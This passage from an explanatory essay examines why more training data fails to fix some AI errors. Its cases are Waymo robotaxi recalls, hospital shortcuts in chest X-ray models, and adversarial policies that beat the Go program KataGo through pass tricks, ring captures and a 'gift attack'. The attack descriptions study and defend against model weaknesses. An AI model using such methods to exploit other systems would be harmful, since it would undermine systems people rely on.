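On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the event in San Antonio. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, submitted to NHTSA on 6 May 2026, Waymo writes that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, saying that on faster roads they may slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

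The car detected the water, so a lack of flooded roads in the training data isn't the obvious explanation. After detecting water, the software still has to judge whether it is too deep and decide what to do.

Suppose that driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for a puddle. The car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 2%. If engineers have set the software to stop only above 20%, the car will drive into water even when it correctly estimates a 10% chance that the water is too deep. More examples of floods can make the estimate more accurate, but they won't change a threshold that engineers set by hand. If the software had instead estimated a 1% chance for water that was in fact too deep, better training data might have fixed the problem. The phrase "potentially untraversable" could describe either case.

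Waymo says the defect occurs only on faster roads, where a car that stops in its lane risks being hit from behind. That risk may have made the software less likely to stop, in which case the fault lay in how it weighed a rear collision against driving into water. The car may also have detected the water too late. At 40 mph, a car braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 53 metres to stop. The filing doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water. If that distance was short, more recordings of water seen from far away could have helped.

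The depth of floodwater is also hard to judge, because muddy water hides the road from both cameras and lasers. Extra images would help only if they contained some clue to the depth, such as a half-covered kerb.

The final remedy could show which of these explanations is right, but Waymo was still developing it when it filed the report. NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

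### Closed ramps and gaps between cones

The freeway failures involved many more cars. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the cars did not recognize the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including better awareness of closures.

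On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. According to Waymo, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The filing doesn't identify the other hazards or specify how many of the cars each cause affected.

Waymo stopped freeway trips again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The software update helped cars recognize construction zones better, gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on 29 July that the service was returning.

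In the autumn the cars entered closed lanes again:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs the software update |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
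| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

The autumn counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two events when it imposed the ban. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates them to 5 and 6 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame in the first event. In the second, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were holding back traffic.

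### How much missing coverage explains

Of all Waymo's recalls, the construction-zone failures are the best evidence that a lack of coverage limits its cars. Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to a failure of recognition, and software usually gets better at recognizing a sign or a row of cones when it has more examples. Failures also returned after an update intended to improve recognition, as one would expect if the update taught the software to recognize the spring closures and the cars then met different ones.

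Waymo's preparation for freeways could have left such gaps. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that the company used the same software and sensors as on city streets, and prepared them for freeways with closed-course tests and simulation. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* adds that Waymo made training examples by varying the car's behaviour, the actions of other road users and the surroundings in synthetic scenes. Such scenes can cover many combinations of the factors that engineers vary, but they may contain only one kind of ramp-closure sign if nobody varies its design or position, however many scenes are made.

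Waymo's employees and guests had also travelled millions of miles on freeways before the launch. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* quotes co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calling freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human as backup. Most freeway miles involve little except lane keeping, so millions of them may include few closures.

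TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, not a rare case. Waymo attributes its cars' autumn entries into these zones to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Both can be right, because construction zones can be common while most of their layouts are rare. Suppose six factors describe a closure, such as the type of sign, the spacing of the cones and the lighting, and each has four values. There are then 4,096 possible layouts but only 240 pairs of values from different factors. A fleet that has encountered 1,000 randomly arranged closures has seen at most a quarter of the layouts, but almost certainly every pair. Whether its data is adequate depends on how many conditions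 must coincide to cause a failure, and nobody has published that number for Waymo's software.

The 24 entries from spring and autumn may involve only a few different road layouts. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Several cars probably met the same closure, and since they share their software, one unfamiliar layout could have caused the same error in all of them. A warning from the first car could have protected the others without any retraining.

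The counts also don't show how much the June update helped. Waymo's June filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later recall lists 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The daily rates are similar, but the fleet had grown, Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The June filing also mentions "other events" that it doesn't count. The update may have made freeway driving considerably safer per mile while leaving a problem too serious for regulators to accept.

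The main alternative explanation is how the software ranks hazards. If a car in the Bay Area recognized the closed lane but entered it to avoid something else, more pictures of cones would not have kept it out. More data could still have helped if the software learned its priorities from examples, but only if those examples showed a closed lane together with another hazard. The autumn failures don't show which explanation is right either, because the June update changed both recognition and ranking.

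Waymo could distinguish between these explanations using the recordings it already has. Engineers would replay each entry into a closed lane in a closed-loop simulation and give the planning software the correct position of every closed lane. If the simulated car still entered, failure to recognize the closure was not the limit. If it stayed out, they could run the controlled retraining test described earlier, with more closures as the added data. The filing doesn't mention either test.

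The incident on 6 November was different because it involved a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews remove debris or clear a crash ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Waymo's June update had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, this applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open stretch of freeway might not meet that condition.

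Better use of general knowledge might have prevented this failure, even without the obvious step of adding recordings of traffic breaks to the training data. Hogan writes that the first traffic break he met confused him, but he slowed down anyway because a police officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want to be passed. He had no examples of the manoeuvre and worked out the response from familiar parts. A traffic break also lasts long enough for a slower vision-language model to interpret it.

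### An officer hidden by traffic

Recall 26E087 concerns a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car-enthusiast website AutoSpies, gives the fullest account. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters report in The Straits Times confirms that the car followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

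The car must have recognized the signal, or at least responded correctly to it. Its next action looks like a failure of memory. When a junction is clear and no officer is in view, the right action depends on whether an officer has just ordered the car to wait, which the scene at that moment may not show.

If software uses only the current view, more data cannot teach it to tell a clear junction from one where an officer, now hidden, has told the car to wait. Suppose an officer has done so in one out of 10,000 moments that look the same. Moving is right the other 9,999 times, so the software will learn to move. If engineers add examples until half of the training moments have a hidden officer, it may instead learn to wait at clear junctions. Software that keeps a record of the officer's signal can get both cases right.

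Most driving software keeps some record of the past. The research models in Waymo's scaling study, for example, received the previous five seconds. If the software in the recalled cars had a similar limit, an officer hidden for six seconds would no longer have appeared in its input. No published source gives the length of the recalled cars' record or how long the traffic hid the officer. A longer record would make the right decision possible, but the software might still need examples of officers disappearing from view to learn that their orders still apply. Engineers could also write a rule that keeps a car stopped until an officer releases it or a remote assistant confirms that the officer has gone.

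AutoSpies suggests that the car "apparently forgot" the instruction, but that is the site's interpretation, and other explanations are possible. The software may have kept a record of the signal but given it too little weight once the junction looked clear, which would be another failure of ranking. The car also entered the junction while a large obstruction hid part of the approaching traffic. Edging forward until it could see past the obstruction might have prevented the collision, even if the software had kept no record of the officer's signal.

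A coverage report based on single scenes would miss this failure. It could list both an officer at a junction and crossing traffic as covered without recording that the traffic had hidden the officer after the signal to stop. The report would need to include the earlier signal as a separate factor. As with the robot arms, the order of events adds combinations that a list of scenes doesn't contain.

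Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and apparently finished on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The update's content isn't public, so it is unclear whether Waymo added memory, changed a rule or retrained a model.

### Driving in fewer conditions

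Waymo also responded to both floods and closed lanes by keeping its cars out of the conditions that caused trouble. On the day of the San Antonio flood, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. All the recalled cars had this restriction by the end of the day. Collecting data, retraining a model and testing it would have taken much longer.

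Such a restriction shrinks the operational design domain, so fewer combinations need covering. In the earlier example of ten factors with five values each, excluding one road type removes a fifth of the combinations. Excluding it only in heavy rain removes 4% and keeps most of the service. But keeping cars off freeways entirely also avoids every freeway hazard that nobody thought to list, which no amount of data collection can do.

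In California, a company can't set its operating domain alone. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the DMV approved a larger domain for the company on 21 November 2025. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV reduced it on 11 November 2026 by changing Waymo's permit to exclude freeways.

A restriction works only if something tells the software that a forbidden condition applies:

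| Excluded condition | How the software can know | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Freeways | Map | Very little |
| Fast roads likely to flood | Weather data and map | Floods without local rain, or on roads nobody marked |
| Planned lane closures | Notices from road authorities | Closures that move, start early or go unannounced |
| Closures met on the road | The car's own recognition | Any closure that the car fails to recognize |

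A restriction that relies on the car to detect where it applies does not protect against the detection failures that made it necessary. For example, a car that cannot recognize a closed lane also cannot detect that it has reached the edge of its permitted domain.

This is probably part of why Waymo's earlier precautions did not prevent the three entries on 9 November. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents it cited happened despite a previous restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo's cars were still using freeways on 9 November, so to keep them out of closed lanes, either Waymo had to know about each closure in advance or the cars had to detect it at the scene. In its account of the filing, AutoSpies doesn't say which of these failed that day or whether the closures were planned. The ban two days later removed the need for both in California.

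The flood restriction may have had similar gaps. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, even though the 20 April restriction was already in place. That restriction applied to faster roads, and the later floods may have been on slower ones. If so, Waymo had based the restriction on the event it knew about and left out slower roads with the same hazard.

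By 17 November Waymo had also stopped freeway trips outside California. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. The rest of the service continued. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, trips to airports or between distant parts of a city can take much longer on local streets. Those streets also have more junctions and pedestrians, so the detours may replace some freeway risks with different risks.

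Restricting where robotaxis drive also slows the collection of data that might make the restriction unnecessary, because a fleet that stays off freeways records no freeway closures. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but these tests cost more per mile than driverless trips with paying passengers.

The DMV will consider lifting the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. On 30 November Rivers reported that the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. Even a good remedy would take time to prove. By the rule used earlier for test miles, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Ten cars passing the same row of cones on the same night should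 count as little more than one encounter.

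## Chest X-ray models trained on data from more hospitals

Adding training data sometimes makes a medical imaging model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added a second hospital's images and trained again. In 43% of settings, adding the second hospital's images lowered accuracy for the patients the model served worst.

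### Four collections and nine labels

The images came from four public collections, each of which the study treats as one hospital. The share of sick patients varies widely between them:

| Collection | Images | Any disease | Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 243,000 | 50.73% | 11.83% | 4.19% |
| CheXpert | 192,000 | 70.35% | 26.01% | 9.25% |
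| NIH | 113,000 | 28.04% | 2.11% | 4.66% |
| PadChest | 100,000 | 23.03% | 1.23% | 0.31% |

Compton and colleagues trained a separate model for each of nine labels: seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding". They could choose a first hospital and another to add in twelve ways, which makes 108 settings across the nine labels. Every model was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network that was already several years old.

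Every test used images from both hospitals, so the added data was the kind the test required. The researchers divided the test images into four groups, for sick and healthy patients at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies. This worst-group accuracy is low if a model misses most of the sick patients at one hospital, even when its average accuracy is high.

Adding a hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings. When the team cut the combined data to the size of the original dataset, the share rose to 51%. A second hospital therefore didn't reliably help, but these figures don't show that it usually does harm, because chance alone would lower accuracy about half the time if the added hospital made no difference. Median worst-group accuracy was also low to begin with, at 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart.

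Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that combining two hospitals' data raised average accuracy. Both results can be right, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy for the worst-served group falls.

### How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

Hospitals use different scanners and settings, which leave traces throughout an image. Compton and colleagues trained a network on only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each X-ray, and it correctly distinguished MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time. Models trained only to detect disease also computed features that identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals not in their training data.

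This information is useful to a model when disease rates differ between hospitals. For example, a model trained on CheXpert and PadChest to predict the label "any disease" could call every CheXpert image diseased and every PadChest image healthy. It would correctly label 135,000 CheXpert images and 77,000 PadChest images, an accuracy of 73%, without using any signs of disease in the images. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero, because it would miss every sick patient in PadChest.

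Real models combine the hospital with signs of disease. Suppose an X-ray shows faint signs that are ten times as common in patients with oedema as in others. By Bayes' rule, these signs multiply the odds of oedema by ten:

| | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with oedema | 26.01% | 1.23% |
| Odds before seeing the signs | 0.35 | 0.0125 |
| Odds after seeing the signs | 3.5 | 0.125 |
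| Probability of oedema | 78% | 11% |

If the model reports oedema whenever the probability exceeds 50%, it detects the CheXpert patient's oedema but misses the PadChest patient's, although both images show the same signs. A model trained on CheXpert alone would have no basis for treating the images differently and would give both about 78%, so adding PadChest to the training data causes the model to miss a case it would otherwise have detected.

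The results fit this account. For most diseases, worst-group accuracy fell more when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. In 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell, the model also became more accurate on groups where the hospital shortcut gives the right answer and less accurate on groups where it gives the wrong one.

Some of the loss may have a simpler cause. Adding a hospital with few sick patients lowers the overall disease rate in the training data, so a model may become less likely to report disease anywhere, even if its predictions don't depend on which hospital an X-ray came from. The 11% estimate is also correct as long as oedema stays that rare among PadChest's patients. The harm comes from using one cut-off for both hospitals, or using the model in a ward where the disease is more common.

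### When balancing the hospitals helps

Compton and colleagues tried removing healthy images from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same rate. In the oedema example, PadChest would keep its 1,230 sick patients and about 3,500 of its 98,770 healthy ones. The starting odds would then be equal, and both patients in the table would get 78%. However, this would discard 95% of the PadChest images.

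Balancing improved results in 45 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital had done harm, and 33 of those ended up better than training on the first hospital alone. Where the second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 settings. The share of settings where adding a hospital did harm fell from 43% to about 19%. The benefit was greatest where disease rates differed most.

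Some of the failures occurred because balancing reduced the amount of data. When the researchers held dataset size constant, balancing did worse than not balancing in 16% of settings, down from 27%.

Balancing can also fail when a model can't identify the hospital with certainty. Suppose a disease and one hospital's older scanners both make lungs look hazy. Even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals, a hint that a hazy image came from an older scanner makes the disease less likely, because the scanner could explain the haze. Using such hints can therefore still improve the model's predictions during training, but they may also mislead it. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, and the features of the atelectasis models identified the hospital less reliably than those of other models (93% against 99%).

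### Newer studies of added data

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of harm. The researchers started with 5,997 exams from a Canadian breast-screening programme, 149 of them suspicious, then added only abnormal cases from two outside collections. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the same Canadian test exams, the model's AUC fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, and it fell further as they added more sources. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which rules out the simpler explanation above.

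Every outside image in training was abnormal, so an unfamiliar look always indicated abnormality there, but it was no help in the test. The same image features could be used to identify which collection an exam came from almost perfectly. The researchers trained only the model's last layer, and retraining the whole network might give a different result.

In *SpurBreast* (2025), a study of breast MRI, the scanner's magnetic field strength correlated with the label in the training data. Accuracy was nearly 100% on validation data with the same correlation and about 50% on test data. When the label correlated with ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery instead, test accuracy stayed above 70%. A correlated feature seems to lower test accuracy more when it is easier to see in the image.

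Adding images from the hospital where a model will be used improves it more dependably. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) further trained two open models on up to 3.5 million X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. On some tasks, 30,000 of these images were enough to beat the original models, one of which was trained on about 840,000 X-rays from elsewhere. Both models already had their broader training, so this is not evidence that a hospital could do without it.

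It is still unclear whether today's models work equally well across hospitals. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), every entry scored higher on X-rays from an outside hospital than on those from the main source. The organizers caution that the outside test set was small and had a different mix of diseases.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A shortcut can also arise within one hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a model trained on the NIH collection, whose labels record a collapsed lung but not a drain. A radiologist on the team labeled the drains in the test images.

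The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis because they haven't been treated yet. About 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so those cases dominated the average. If the model had guessed at random on the rest, a weighted average would still give 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Newer models have the same weakness. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained models on these images:

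| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 1,753 | 266 |
| No chest drain | 626 | 2,113 |

Every combination is present, but as with the huskies and wolves described earlier, some are more common than others, so a shortcut usually works. The rule "a drain means a collapsed lung" is right for 81% of the images. When the researchers trained only a new final layer for each model, MedImageInsight found 97% of small collapsed lungs when there was a drain, but all eight models did no better than guessing when there wasn't. After the researchers retrained the whole network, MedImageInsight found 72% of the collapsed lungs without a drain.

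*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports the reverse error. Among patients without a collapsed lung, a model gave the condition a higher confidence score when the X-ray showed a drain. Drains can also make it seem that a model needs more data on another group of patients. Earlier studies found that models detected collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), the difference was no longer significant once men and women had drains equally often. Collecting more X-rays of the sex with worse results could have left the imbalance in drains unchanged.

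Models do poorly on other hidden subgroups for other reasons. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. More examples of subtle fractures might help. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, 43% of abnormal cases showed degenerative disease, yet the model's AUC was 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.91 overall. Only 60% of the cases with degenerative disease had been labeled abnormal, so adding images with equally poor labels would probably not solve the problem.

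### What labelling a subgroup costs

Once someone has identified drains as the problem, labelling a test set is fairly quick. Measuring what share of untreated collapsed lungs a model finds, to within five percentage points, takes about 384 untreated cases. If one collapsed lung in five is untreated, a radiologist has to check 1,920 images of collapsed lungs, which takes eight hours at 15 seconds each.

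A training set is much larger, so researchers usually label a small part by hand and train a drain detector to label the rest. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card and was 97.1% accurate on held-out images. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, had a weaker detector and kept only the images on which it was most confident. This saved labelling time but left them with less data.

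Discovering which subgroup to label is harder. Radiologists can list likely subgroups in advance, or look through a model's errors for a pattern, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did to find the drains. The team also grouped the images automatically by the model's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of collapsed lungs in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few, but the method barely separated the subgroups in the bone collection. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such methods may miss a failing subgroup because training encourages a network to discard details irrelevant to its task, and those may be the details that define the subgroup.

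### Repairing the shortcut without new images

Kina and Petersen built a training set in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. An ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.23 on images that broke it. An AUC below 0.5 means the network usually ranked healthy patients with a drain above sick patients without one.

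If there are as many sick patients as healthy ones, the odds of a collapsed lung are 3 with a drain and 1/3 without. Suppose a sick patient without a drain has lung signs that triple the odds to 1, a probability of 50%. A healthy patient with a drain has clear lungs, which halve the odds to 1.5, or 60%, so the healthy patient ranks above the sick one. If the odds instead start at 1 with or without a drain, the sick patient gets 75% and the healthy one 33%.

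Kina and Petersen made this kind of correction by adjusting the finished model's scores separately for patients with and without drains. The AUC became 0.73 on both kinds of test image, without new X-rays or retraining. The network had therefore learned something about collapsed lungs that the drain had masked, and missing data was not the main limit on that part of its performance. Using the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, the test sets had only 100 images, and 0.73 is still a modest score.

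### New combinations of scan, body part and task

Other research gives a more favourable picture of adding varied data. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, combined 106 datasets covering 11 types of scan, 14 body areas and 13 tasks, such as detecting cancer. They trained a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, then tested whether it could combine familiar parts in new ways. A second model received the same amount of data that shared no scan type, body area or task with the test:

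| Related training data | Test | Accuracy, unrelated data | Accuracy, related data |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of bones, CT scans of brains | X-rays of brains | 49% | 91% |
| CT scans of brains, X-rays of lungs | CT scans of lungs | 50% | 81% |
| CT scans for cancer, X-rays for COVID | CT scans for COVID | 46% | 72% |
| CT scans for patient state, X-rays for cancer | CT scans for cancer | 28% | 28% |
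| X-rays of bones, CT scans of lungs | X-rays of lungs | 32% | 28% |

Cai and colleagues count 37 of their 43 tests as successes. Related data beat unrelated data by at least ten percentage points in 17 tests, but by only one to three points in several others. In a larger experiment with two test datasets, training on all the related data worked about as well as training on all the available data, while unrelated data barely helped. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed all the data that shared the test's scan type, body area or task, even though the total number of images stayed the same.

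A later study by another team, *CrossMed* (Singh, Ujjain and colleagues, 2025), reports a larger effect on less convincing evidence. Its models were 83.2% accurate on unseen combinations after training on related data and 48.7% accurate after training on unrelated data. The benchmark has only five combinations. The paper counts a combination as related if it shares two of its three parts with the unseen one, and no set of related examples in the benchmark supplies all three. If shared parts explained the results, models that had seen none of the parts should have scored no higher than models trained on unrelated data, which could share one part, but they scored 58.1%.

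Neither study treats the hospital as one of the parts to recombine, so neither shows that varied training protects a model from hospital shortcuts.

### Which images to add

The images most likely to help are those showing combinations the dataset lacks, such as sick patients from a hospital that has contributed mostly healthy ones. Another 10,000 PadChest images in the usual proportions would add about 123 patients with oedema and 9,877 without. The disease rate would stay at 1.23%, so recognizing the hospital would remain just as useful for predicting oedema.

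PadChest would need about 34,700 patients with oedema, 28 times as many as it has, to match CheXpert's rate without discarding any data. A hospital can't produce these patients on demand, so researchers remove healthy images or adjust the scores instead. In the breast-screening study, neither outside collection contained any normal exams, so adding more of their images could only strengthen the link between an unfamiliar look and disease.

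## Go programs with unlimited training games

A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself can generate as many training games as its owners have the computing power to run. Researchers can therefore use Go to study the amount of training data separately from what the data covers. Go also rules out several other causes of failure, because the program receives the exact position of every stone, the rules are fixed, and no remote assistant can give it a wrong answer.

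In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its best network had trained on about 56.6 million games, and with enough search it played far better than any human. They trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although human amateurs could beat that opponent.

### How the attackers learned

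In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with search. The network estimates which moves are promising and who will win, and the search explores possible continuations before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level above about 128 visits, a measure of how many positions the search examines.

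The attackers were much smaller networks. Each one trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker set up positions in which KataGo's network, playing without search, passed while it was behind. This worked in 99.9% of games. The researchers then added a rule, without any new training data, that stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still matter, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the new version. However, passing is the best move in some positions, and a later attacker learned to set up those positions to exploit the rule.

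### A ring of stones that looked safe

With the passing rule in place, the team trained another attacker. This attacker places a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker gradually encloses from outside. When the ring runs out of liberties, the attacker captures it and wins.

KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even someone who had played for only a few months might see. Instead, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. More search helped only somewhat:

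| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo still chose a losing move when given a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost.

When Wang and colleagues broke the ring by altering a single stone, the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically, even though the best move and the player in the lead stayed the same. This shows that the ring itself misleads the networks. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such networks struggle to judge groups that loop round and connect to themselves. He also suggested that these groups are normally very rare, though this is his expert impression and isn't based on a count.

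A ring could cause such an error if a network judges a group by passing a count of liberties from stone to stone. The count would be correct for a chain with two ends, but in a ring it could return to stones it had already passed and include the same liberties twice, making a group close to capture look safe. KataGo's network has not been shown to work this way, but such an error would be consistent with its confidence.

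### Why millions of games left a gap

Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. If each of KataGo's 56.6 million training games had contained 300 new ones, it would have trained on about 17 billion, a negligible share. Yet KataGo plays very well in positions it has never seen, so not having trained on a particular position can't explain its losses. It lacked experience with a kind of position in which the patterns it had learned elsewhere lead it to the wrong answer.

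Self-play may keep that kind of position rare. If KataGo's network rates rings as safe, neither side has a reason to attack or defend one, so games seldom end in a way that would correct their shared error. Doubling the number of games then mostly adds more ordinary games, much as extra recordings of good drivers add few examples of a car recovering from a mistake.

Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These programs and KataGo were trained separately, so the cause is probably something they share, such as self-play or the type of network. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server.

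### Adding rings to the training games

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring attack under way. He had spent hours choosing contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning with rings again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest as KataGo's training went on. All the results below are for KataGo at 4,096 visits:

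| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before ring training | Original | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65% |
| May 2024, after new positions were added | Same as in December | 3% |
| May 2024 | Newly retrained | 75% |

The drop from 65% to 3% is close to the result of a controlled retraining test. Earlier networks of the same design kept losing to this attacker even as they trained on more games. The attacker's win rate fell substantially once Wu added positions from its games to the training data in February 2024, so the failure was largely due to gaps in what the training data covered.

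But the repair did not work against other rings. The newest attacker, which makes larger, oblong rings, needed 293 days of additional training on one graphics processor. KataGo's May 2024 network had taken the equivalent of about 41,500 such days. Even at 65,536 visits, KataGo lost 56% of its games to this attacker.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's plain-language account, explains that the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. KataGo then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, and a group that had seemed dead comes back to life. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. After Wu added such positions to the training, the attack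 won none of 200 games. He also found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the ring training had probably not caused the weakness.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu had added new positions only after someone discovered an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to find attacks before others did by training their own attacker alongside KataGo. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the latest attacker and the rest from self-play. They then retrained the attacker against the updated KataGo.

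After nine rounds of training against attackers, KataGo could beat all of them. The researchers then trained a final attacker, which won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two other attackers, trained without access to the intermediate networks, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The training had therefore made some attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched deeply.

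All these attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all. KataGo's network did not reliably transfer what it had learned about one ring to the next.

The repaired network also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the original 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits. Finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

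### A different kind of network

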